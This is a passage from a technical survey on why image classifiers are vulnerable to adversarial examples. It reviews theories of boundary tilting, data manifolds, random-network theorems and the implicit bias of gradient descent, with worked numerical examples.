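Tanay and Griffin disputed Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument. They pointed out that the clean image's score, like the change an attack makes to it, is a sum over all the coordinates, so both grow with the size of the image. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. The ℓ2 change that fooled the classifier on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the length of the images, and was no less visible.

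They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. An attacker who follows the gradient turns the black half grey and then white, which changes the image's true class.

Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to the angle of the classifier's boundary. Suppose two classes differ along one direction, in which the data have a variance of 1, and the data barely vary in a second direction, with a variance of one millionth. A classifier that uses only the first direction has a tilt of 0°. As the tilt increases, the classifier relies more on the second direction and its boundary turns towards the data. By Tanay and Griffin's formula for normally distributed data,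 increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of points. Compared with no tilt, a tilt of 89° changes about 1.8% of labels but brings the boundary more than 50 times closer to a typical point. If the data did not vary at all in the second direction, tilting would change no labels.

Tanay and Griffin blamed the boundary's tilt during training on overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the training set. They replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white task with pure noise. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the classifier's weights stayed within 3° of the direction joining the averages of the two classes. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and its weights turned 87° away from that direction. Nearly invisible, noise-like changes could then fool it, although it was still linear.

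On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty likewise increased the angle, from about 4° to 83°. The classifiers made the fewest test errors at an intermediate penalty strength, so the most tilted ones were also less accurate than they could have been. The researchers suggested that deep networks have a nonlinear form of the same problem.

Overfitting is probably not the whole reason. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance before training, the classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, yet changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. The penalty no longer helped, because small weights on the rescaled data could be enormous weights on the original pixels. Overfitting to a fixed training set also can't explain the errors on the concentric spheres, because the main network there trained on fresh points throughout.

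### How much data would cover the space around the manifold?

To resist every change of up to ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube has the full dimension of the input space, even if the manifold is only a curve. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) used this to argue that adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training. They modelled adversarial training as a method that guarantees the right label only within a ball around each training point.

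One of their tasks has two parallel square sheets, each 20 units wide, with a gap of 2 between them. Balls of radius 1 centred on a grid of 225 points on each sheet cover both sheets completely, but they don't cover the tubes of radius 1 around the sheets. By the researchers' volume formulas, the balls cover at most about 3.5/d of each tube, where d is the dimension of the space. That is 3.5% in 100 dimensions and about 0.1% in 3,072. Covering each tube in 3,072 dimensions would take at least 195,000 points.

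For a flat k-dimensional manifold, the minimum number of points needed grows as the codimension to the power k/2. If k is 20, doubling the codimension multiplies that minimum by about 1,000.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then trained networks adversarially on the two sheets with ε = 1. Attacks with changes smaller than this still succeeded, and they became easier as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but still less so than a nearest-neighbour classifier with the original 450 points, which made no errors under attack.

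The data shortage therefore depends on how a method classifies the space between its training points. The two sheets lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary halfway between them, and a classifier that finds this boundary is right everywhere in both tubes. The theorem shows that a classifier can be right throughout the training balls and still be wrong in parts of the tubes, but not that every form of adversarial training must fail there. Nearest neighbours works here because the training points cover the sheets densely. Such coverage is impossible on a 500-dimensional sphere, where nearest neighbours fails even without an attack.

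The researchers also measured the direction of attacks on networks trained to separate two concentric circles. A perturbation is normal to a circle if it has no component along the circle. The table compares their results with the share expected from random directions, calculated from the geometry.

| Codimension of the circles | Attacks within 10° of normal | Random directions within 10° of normal |
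|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | more than 99.9% |

At high codimension, nearly every direction is almost normal to the circle, so an attack's alignment with the normal directions is little evidence about the network. At codimension 1 the alignment is far above chance, but there the normal direction points straight at or away from the other circle, and an attack on a sensible classifier should move along that same line. The stronger evidence for the off-manifold explanation is that robustness fell steadily as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added dimensions, even though the circles stayed the same and 1,000 training points covered each one densely.

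### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an account of how training brings the boundary so close. In its simplified picture, natural images form a flat horizontal sheet in the middle of a cube, with red and blue patches arranged like a chessboard. In a simulation of this task, the trained network's decision boundary ran almost parallel to the sheet, passing just below the red patches and just above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between them as one might expect.

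Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves close to the whole manifold. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow bumps that put each training example on the correct side. They argue that networks develop steep changes in confidence perpendicular to the manifold because shallow bumps are then enough to separate the classes.

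In this model, a short step up or down through the sheet-like boundary produces an adversarial example. The step does not resemble the target class because it is perpendicular to the direction in which images of that class lie. In thousands of dimensions, a vector perpendicular to the manifold usually has many small positive and negative entries, so it looks like noise.

The researchers watched both phases directly in two and three dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network, they measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary during training. It fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fluctuated without falling further. But the distance was already small before training, so clinging may not explain most of the boundary's closeness to the images in high dimensions.

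They also approximated the manifold for real images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. For each image, they split PGD perturbations into a part along the reconstructed manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was much larger and was almost entirely responsible for changing the label. The part along the manifold was small but often meaningful. In one example, it began to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2.

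The size of the perpendicular part is weaker evidence than it seems that adversarial examples lie off the natural data. An autoencoder's manifold typically has 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the image space, so even random noise is mostly perpendicular to it. The autoencoder also discards some fine detail in real photographs, so a change off its manifold may follow a direction in which photographs do vary slightly, as in boundary tilting.

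Direct measurements of the boundary are further evidence against the model. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary also stayed close in most directions between them.

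A nearly flat boundary cannot be close to an image in so many perpendicular directions, because every direction perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary runs parallel to it. With ten classes, an image can have several such boundaries around it, but at most nine, one for each wrong class. The boundary must therefore curve around images more than the gently dimpled sheet picture suggests. The same measurements are evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

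Under this model, Shamir and colleagues also expected adversarial training to deepen the dimples and make the boundary turn more sharply. Paiton and colleagues found that it moved the boundary farther away, as deeper dimples would, but made it flatter. They measured curvature only at selected boundary points, so the boundary could turn more sharply elsewhere. Shamir and colleagues left open why adversarial examples transfer between networks, though they hoped the shared shape of the image manifold would help explain it.

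### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues proved that off-manifold fragility arises in a simple network with one hidden layer of ReLU units when the training data lie in a flat subspace. For example, the last ℓ of the d input coordinates could be zero in every training example. In their setup, training changes only the weights into the hidden layer.

A weight on one of these coordinates always multiplies zero during training, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its random initial value. These untrained weights have no effect on natural inputs, but an attacker can make them affect the output by making the empty coordinates nonzero. The same argument works for any flat subspace through the origin, because rotating the coordinates turns it into this case. It also explains the result for the concentric circles, where every added dimension gave the network another set of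 untrained weights.

The first theorem gives the slope of the output perpendicular to the data. If k of the m hidden units are active, the slope is very likely to be at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

Suppose that CIFAR-sized inputs lie in a 216-dimensional subspace and half of the units are active. The output's slope perpendicular to the subspace is then at least 0.48. If the coordinates have a typical size of 1, an input has a length of about 55. At a constant slope, a perpendicular change of about 10 would reduce an output of 5 to zero without moving the input any closer to the other class.

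The researchers also proved that a suitable perturbation exists, since a steep slope at one point does not guarantee that the output will cross zero. To lower a positive output, the attacker adds up the leftover weights of the hidden units that lower the output and subtracts those of the units that raise it. Random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the units hardly interfere with each other. A step in the resulting direction therefore increases the input to each unit that lowers the output and decreases the input to each unit that raises it. Reversing the step raises a negative output. The attacker can use the same direction for every input, changing only the sign and length of the step.

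This second theorem requires far more empty dimensions than hidden units. With 3,072 input coordinates, it allows at most eight hidden units. Its constants are also large. If a quarter of the units are active and work against the current label, the guaranteed perturbation length is about 47 times the network's output, which exceeds the length of a typical input once the output is above 1.2. The theorem shows how fragility scales in very high dimensions, but it does not predict the size of attacks on CIFAR-10 networks.

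Melamed and colleagues also proved that starting with smaller weights, or penalising large weights during training, can make the network more robust in these directions. Both methods shrink the leftover weights. Because shrinking them reduces the vulnerability, this is better evidence that they cause it than a correlation would be. The experiments suggest the benefit may extend to deeper networks.

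The proof supports the dimpled manifold model's claim that slopes perpendicular to the data are steep, but not the reason Shamir and colleagues gave for it. In this setting, the leftover weights have no effect on the output on the data, so they cannot make training easier. The argument is incomplete for photographs, which vary at least slightly in most directions. Even a little variance in a direction gives the weights some gradient, and training can then increase the slope, as in boundary tilting, or reduce it.

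### Errors on the manifold

Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, as the attack confined to the concentric spheres showed. Several defences try to remove errors by moving altered inputs back onto the manifold. This would work if every adversarial example were off the manifold, but it doesn't correct errors on inputs that are already on it.

The spheres are an extreme case because each has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, a codimension of only 1. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) looked for errors on the manifold of images. They used synthetic images, whose manifold they knew exactly, and real images of handwritten characters, clothing and faces. For the real images, they trained a generator that turns a short list of numbers into an image. Their on-manifold attack changes these numbers instead of the pixels,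 so the result is always an image the generator can produce.

Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but that attacks confined to it also succeed. Networks with fewer test errors resisted on-manifold attacks better, and training on on-manifold adversarial examples improved accuracy on new images. Resistance to ordinary attacks was not tied to test accuracy in this way. The researchers concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors that an attacker finds by searching for them.

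This conclusion depends on how well the generator represents natural images. A generated face can be blurred or odd in ways that no photograph is, so a misclassified image on the generator's manifold may still lie off the manifold of natural images. The synthetic images avoid this problem, but they are much simpler than photographs.

Shamir and colleagues confined PGD attacks either to the manifold their autoencoder learned or to the directions perpendicular to it, and compared how much each attack had to change an image. The perpendicular attacks needed much smaller changes, only slightly larger than those of an unrestricted attack. The on-manifold attacks made visible changes towards the new class, such as colouring an aeroplane and shortening its wings to make it more like a bird.

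The sphere theorem helps explain why errors along the manifold can be so much farther away. Its limit depends on the dimension of the data, not the number of pixels. At a 1% error rate, the upper limit on the average distance to an error rises from about 0.10 in 500 dimensions to about 0.5 in 20 dimensions, and the lower dimension is closer to some estimates for a single class of photographs. If natural images are that low-dimensional, concentration of measure does not force rare errors to be close to every other image along the manifold. The theorem also does not cover errors off the manifold, which the usual error rate does not count.

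### What does a network confidently call a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class, rather than the shape of natural data. They define the network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as all images that it labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, whether or not they look like cats. They hypothesize that this set has so many dimensions that it passes close to every image, including photographs of dogs and aeroplanes.

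To sample the set, they start from an image with each pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They repeatedly follow the gradient that increases the network's confidence in "cat", clip any value that leaves this range, and stop once the confidence passes 90%. Each new random start gives another sample.

They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the samples' principal directions:

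(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 100. The two-nearest-neighbours method compares the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbour with the distance to its second-nearest. These distances become more similar as the dimension rises. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so the larger values are lower bounds.

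| Set of images | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| Natural photographs of one type of scene | about 20 | about 45 |
| Images that CLIP matches to a description of the scene | more than 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

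The images in the first three rows have 3,072 values each, and those in the last two have 150,528. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The set for a string of random letters had as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise.

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues used a toy model in which the set is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

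(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths. The first term is the distance perpendicular to the ellipsoid, and it disappears when d equals D. The second is the remaining distance along the ellipsoid's own dimensions. In their simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

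The distance falls this far because the large ellipsoids are wide as well as high-dimensional. A ball with a radius of 1 also has all 3,072 dimensions, but by the formula a typical point is still 21.6 away from it, compared with 22.6 for two random points. Even for the large ellipsoids, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an attack with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image a distance of at most 1.74. The toy model shows how a large set can come relatively close to every image, but it doesn't reproduce the tiny changes that fool real networks.

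The researchers then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and those manifolds were farther from random noise, with squared distances ranging from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern but were slightly smaller. In a few of the lowest-dimensional manifolds, searches that started from noise produced recognisable animals. These manifolds came from the most robust networks, including one with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, whose manifolds for horses, dogs and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

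The sampling method produces part of this pattern. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, the samples are still almost pure noise and have nearly the same dimension. A million samples of uniform noise, each with 3,072 values, have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063, compared with 3,060 for the ordinary network. The high figure therefore mainly reflects how close the search stopped to its starting point. Becoming confident after so small a change is another form of the fragility that dimension is supposed to explain.

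The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of natural cat photographs, which are only some of the images that a person would call a cat. A photograph of a cat still looks like a cat after slight changes in all 3,072 coordinates, so the set of images that people accept as cats also extends in every direction. People would certainly reject the noise images that the network accepts, but the experiment doesn't measure how large the set that people accept is.

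A network can also be considerably robust without a low dimension. One network in the study had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network, although its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs and its samples still looked like noise. A low dimension may still be necessary for the much higher robustness that people have.

The correlation doesn't establish whether dimension affects robustness. Adversarial training penalises confident answers that a small change can produce, so it could increase robustness and, as a side effect, make the search move farther from its starting noise. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifolds. Doing that without adversarial examples, then measuring robust accuracy, would test whether dimension causes fragility or is another measure of it.

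## Do architecture and training make networks fragile?

Theorems that cover every classifier cannot explain why networks misclassify inputs after changes that people ignore, so other researchers have looked for the cause in the networks' architecture and training. Some have proved that tiny input changes flip the answers of untrained networks, whatever the data. Others have proved that ordinary training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

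### A linear function with random weights

A network starts training with random weights. The simplest function of this kind multiplies each coordinate of an input x by a random weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" or "no" according to the sign of the total, w · x. The boundary between the two answers is flat, and its distance from x is

|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 length of x and θ is the angle between x and w. In d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given input, for the same reason that most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any equator. The cosine is typically about 1/√d, so the boundary is about ‖x‖/√d away. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55.4, and an attacker who knows w can flip the answer with a change of about 1.8% of the image's length.

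Random weights also help fill a gap in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, which didn't specify how fast the weights shrink as images get larger. The usual starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√d, which keeps the output's typical size the same for small and large images. Their absolute values then add up to about 0.8√d, so the ε needed to flip the answer falls in proportion to 1/√d. If pixel values have a typical size of 0.5, that ε is about 2.9/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4/255 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values.

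Large images don't force this on every classifier, because one that averages neighbouring pixels can avoid it.

### Why random networks behave in the same way

A random network is not linear, but close to a given input it is nearly so. Most proofs of this use three facts about the network's output f and its gradient. In the version by Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, they are:

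1. The output is small, at most a in absolute value.
2. The gradient at x is large, with a length of at least C.
3. The gradient is stable. Anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from x, it differs from the gradient at x by at most C/3.

The gradient is therefore at least 2C/3 long throughout that region. An attacker who follows it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips. The numbers a and C do not grow with d, while an input with coordinates of typical size 1 has a length of about √d. The change to the input is therefore 1/√d of its length, up to a constant factor.

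The two-layer network studied by Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, shows where the three facts come from. It has k hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x)

Each aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, each weight vector wⱼ has length about 1, and x has length √d. The input to each unit then follows a standard normal distribution. Because the signs are random, the units' contributions mostly cancel, and the output is typically about √½, or 0.71, in size. About half the units are active, and similar cancellation gives the gradient a length of about 0.71 too. The boundary is therefore about 1 away from x, while a CIFAR-sized input has length 55.4. A step of length 1 changes the input to a typical unit by only about 0.018, so fewer than 1% of units switch on or off and the gradient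 hardly changes.

The proof is difficult because the attacker's direction, the gradient, depends on the same weights as the output. Bubeck and colleagues therefore had to prove stability for all directions at once.

### How far the theorems reach

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result of this kind for ℓ2 changes. Their result covers ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Enough units stay active near the input to keep the gradient large, so an attacker who follows it in very small steps soon flips the sign of the output. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, for two-layer networks, the layers don't have to shrink and a single gradient step is enough. For ReLU units, they also showed that a step in one fixed direction works for every input.

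Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. They also proved that the result requires some limit on depth. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function. Small changes to the input then have no effect on the network's answer because the answer hardly depends on the input at all.

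The early theorems excluded networks with exponentially many units, which left open whether extreme width might protect a network. Montanari and Wu (2022) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that it does not. Whether a unit is active at x depends only on the component of its weights in the direction of x, so they could treat the rest as freshly drawn random weights. They then needed to show near-linearity only along the gradient, not in every direction. This also let them cover a much wider range of activation functions.

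Convolutional networks were harder to analyse because they apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so their layers contain far fewer independent random numbers. Daniely proved in 2025 that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks, but not at the smallest possible distance, and the proof gave no way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel solved both problems by showing that, for a fixed input, one gradient step of constant length flips the answer with a probability of at least 95%. They used a Fourier decomposition to split each convolutional layer into small blocks that act separately, and bounded how much each block can stretch its input.

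| Theorem | Random network | Main conditions | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the last | Many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU or smooth activation | Width less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat greater than d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth, no layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | One gradient step |
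| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation | Widths grow without limit, at any rate | One gradient step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation | Fixed depth, width does not rise much between layers | One gradient step |

These theorems explain why adversarial examples are so easy to find. In a random network, following the gradient is enough to find them. Montanari and Wu point out that isoperimetry does not explain this. The theorems also hold for any distribution of inputs, so they apply to tasks for which a robust classifier exists. Daniely and Schacham argue that these are the tasks that matter, because people solve them without being fooled.

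However, an untrained network is correct about half of the time on a balanced two-class task, so flipping its answer is as likely to correct an error as to cause one. In the terms of Diochnos and colleagues, the theorems concern changes of prediction, not errors.

Some of the theorems also apply only to enormous networks. Bartlett and colleagues' proof assumes that the narrowest layer is wider than a very high power of the logarithm of the widest. Even with one hidden layer and the unspecified constant set to 1, the input and the hidden layer would each need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ dimensions. The proof doesn't establish the smallest size at which the effect occurs, so it may also occur in smaller networks, but evidence about networks of ordinary size has to come from experiments.

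Most importantly, training changes the weights, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear close to their inputs. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks trained to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with the digits scaled to a length of 28. At that length, the theory for random weights predicts adversarial examples at a distance of about 1. Gradient descent found them for most digits at a distance of a few units, which is roughly the predicted size, but trained networks could have adversarial examples at these distances for other reasons. Melamed and colleagues proved that training leaves weights unchanged in directions where the data do not vary, which is one reason to expect some of the randomness to survive.

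### How training chooses between solutions

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in many ways. Gradient descent tends to reach some of these solutions rather than others, and this tendency is called its implicit bias. Researchers have mostly studied this bias to explain why trained networks do well on new data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) that the bias can also make networks fragile.

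They used an earlier theorem about gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks, among others, trained with the logistic or exponential loss. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, but their proportions settle down. The final proportions satisfy the first-order conditions for a solution of this problem:

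make ½‖θ‖² as small as possible, with yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ is the list of all weights and biases, and yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, either +1 or −1. Training favours networks that produce large correct outputs with small weights. For a linear classifier, this means keeping the boundary as far as possible from the training examples, because the distance to the boundary is the output divided by the length of the weight vector. But a network with hidden units can have small weights and still have a boundary close to its inputs.

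Vardi and colleagues give an example with d training inputs in d dimensions. Input xᵢ has the value √d in coordinate i and zero everywhere else. The first half of the inputs have the label +1 and the rest have −1. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per training input, both classify all of them correctly:

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of unit j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
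| Bias of unit j | −1 | 0 |
| Output on each training input | +1 or −1, always correct | +1 or −1, always correct |
| Change needed to flip the answer when d = 3,072 | about 27.7 | at most 2.83 |

In the robust network, each training input activates only its own unit. The other units receive −1 and stay off unless the input moves by at least √d/2. In the fragile network, the other units receive exactly 0, so a tiny change to the input can turn them on. To attack an input with the label +1, the attacker adds 4/d times every input from the other class. This turns on 1,536 units, each of which lowers the output by 4/3,072, so together they lower it by 2, from +1 to −1. The fragile network has smaller weights and biases, so it is the better solution by the criterion that training favours.

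The general theorem covers training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other. A wide enough network could withstand a change proportional to √d in any of them. But if neither label is rare, every network that gradient flow can converge to is vulnerable to a change of order √(d/m), where m is the number of training inputs. This holds for any width and any starting weights.

The proof requires fewer training inputs than dimensions and covers attacks only on those inputs. Vardi and colleagues tested larger training sets in experiments, using d^1.5 points in d dimensions, with d up to 1,000 (about 31,600 points). In every case, one small change, added or subtracted depending on the label, flipped the network's answer on all the points closest to the limit yᵢ · f(xᵢ) = 1. These points made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units had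 almost no effect. However, the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them. Training also continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond the usual stopping point.

### Accurate and fragile on new data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs. The data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and all points in a cluster share a label. Given somewhat more than k training points, every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow can converge to classifies almost all new points correctly. Yet when k is large, changing the input by an amount of order √(d/k) flips nearly all of those answers, although some network withstands changes of √d/8. If the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same points is also robust, so the data contain enough information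 to learn a robust classifier.

The attack uses a single direction, the sum of the positive clusters' centres minus the sum of the negative clusters' centres. The attacker moves positive points backwards along this direction and negative points forwards. The direction depends only on the data distribution, so the same change works against every network that gradient flow might produce. This offers a mechanism for adversarial examples to transfer between networks, including those trained on separate samples, like the ones Szegedy and colleagues trained on two halves of MNIST. It doesn't explain why transfer is weaker between some families of models.

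The theorem describes what happens as d and k grow. At d = 3,072, with exactly perpendicular centres and noise of total length about 1 around them, its conditions allow at most nine clusters. With nine or fewer clusters, √(d/k) is not much smaller than √d, and the theorem's unspecified constants could outweigh the difference.

### Averaging the features

Min and Vidal, whose work is described below, suggested what these fragile networks look like, and Li, Pan and colleagues proved it for a similar task in *Feature Averaging* (2024). Some of the network's hidden units raise its output and others lower it. After training, the weights of every unit that raises the output point towards the average of all the positive cluster centres, and the weights of every unit that lowers it point towards the average of the negative ones. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging.

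The form of the gradient suggests why this happens. Each training example that activates a unit moves the unit's weights towards or away from that example. If the weights start out tiny, different positive clusters move them by nearly equal amounts, so the clusters' centres contribute almost equally to the weights and the unit responds to every positive cluster. This is enough for accuracy, and because the labels only separate two classes, training does not push the unit to distinguish between the clusters.

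Take ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, five positive and five negative, with exactly perpendicular centres. Each centre has a length of 55.4. On the centre of a positive cluster, the averaging network has the output

(sum of the five positive centres) · x / d = 1

because only the input's own centre contributes. An attacker then moves x away from all five positive centres and towards all five negative ones at once. Each unit of distance lowers the output by √(k/d), or 0.057, so the answer flips at a distance of √(d/k), or about 17.5. A classifier that recognises each centre separately can withstand changes of up to about 39.2, half the distance between two centres.

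With ten clusters the difference is only a factor of 2.2, and a change of 17.5 is almost a third of the input's length. Attacks on photographs are much smaller. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most about 6% of its length, if its pixel values have a typical size of 0.5. In this model, averaging would bring the boundary that close only with about 250 clusters. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine many local, meaningful features in more complicated ways. Those features could provide the larger number needed, but nobody has shown that this explains the size of real attacks.

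Unlike the proofs by Vardi, Frei and their colleagues, theirs covers ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps, so it doesn't rely on the limit of infinite training. However, it assumes that the output weights are fixed, that the hidden weights start very small and that d grows at least as fast as k¹⁰.

### What finer labels change

If averaging comes from labels that group different clusters together, labelling each cluster separately should help, and Li and colleagues proved that it does in their model. When they trained a network to identify the cluster and then converted its output to a positive or negative label, each group of hidden units learned a single centre. The resulting classifier withstood changes of a size proportional to √d.

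The finer labels don't guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues constructed another network that classifies the clusters almost perfectly, with a training loss close to zero, but is as fragile as the averaging network. Gradient descent avoids that solution, so its implicit bias leads to a fragile network when training uses two labels and a robust one when it uses k labels.

To look for averaging in a real network, researchers took one already trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network. They trained the new part either on all ten classes or on two groups of five, then compared its weights with the average internal representation of each class. When it was trained on the two groups, the weights were about equally aligned with all five classes in their group. When it was trained on all ten classes, each set of weights was aligned mainly with one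 class. This is good evidence of averaging in the last layers, but the features being averaged came from a network that had already been trained.

The researchers also trained complete networks from scratch on MNIST, with digits grouped as odd or even, and on CIFAR-10, with its classes split into two groups. On both datasets, networks trained with ten labels and then converted to give two answers had higher robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks than networks trained with two labels. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also have ten labels, and attacks still fool them easily. Finer labels improve robustness but don't come close to solving the problem, at least at the level of detail that CIFAR-10 provides.

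### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and changed the hidden units instead. If w is a unit's weight vector, their polynomial ReLU gives the output

ReLU(w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU. With a larger p, the unit responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

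A small calculation shows how this discourages averaging. Suppose a class has five perpendicular clusters with centres of length 1, and each unit has a weight vector of length 1. A unit that points at one centre has a response of 1 to that centre and 0 to the other four. A unit that points at the average of all five has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.447, with each centre. The table gives the sum of its responses to the five centres.

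| Power p | Total response of the averaging unit | Total response of the single-centre unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ReLU) | 2.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 |

With weights of a given size, an ordinary ReLU unit (p = 1) produces more output by averaging, while a unit with p = 3 produces more by specialising. Min and Vidal therefore conjectured that gradient flow from small starting weights finds the averaging network when p = 1 and the specialised one when p is at least 3. If p is too large, units barely respond to any input and training stalls.

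They proved how robust the two kinds of network are, but not that training produces them. For K clusters with little noise, the averaging network can be fooled by a change of about 1/√K, while the specialised network with p of at least 2 withstands changes of up to about √2/2, or 0.71. The power again explains the difference, because it stops an attacker from gaining by spreading a change over many clusters. Turning on ten opposing ReLU units by 0.1 each has a combined effect of 1, but the squares of those outputs add up to only 0.1.

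Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU in their own setting. In Min and Vidal's experiments on real data sets, shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks. Together with the results on finer labels, this is evidence that gradient descent is not the only cause of fragility. The same training method can produce a robust or a fragile network, depending on the labels, the data and the activation function.

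### How fast does gradient descent become robust?

In 2025 the same two researchers proved that gradient flow reaches robust solutions on clustered data when the network uses polynomial ReLU units. But gradient flow is an idealisation, and a proof about where it ends up doesn't limit how many steps a computer would need to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied the number of steps in nearly the smallest possible case. Their network had two hidden units with ordinary ReLU, and they trained it on two points on a number line, −1 labelled negative and +1 labelled positive. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point.

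Here the implicit bias favours robustness. Once the network classifies both points correctly with a loss below 0.5, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size moves the boundary towards 0. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that, for almost all starting weights that meet this condition, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps. Halving the remaining distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

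The boundary's position explains the slow rate. If the two units have weights w₁ and w₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, the boundary eventually lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

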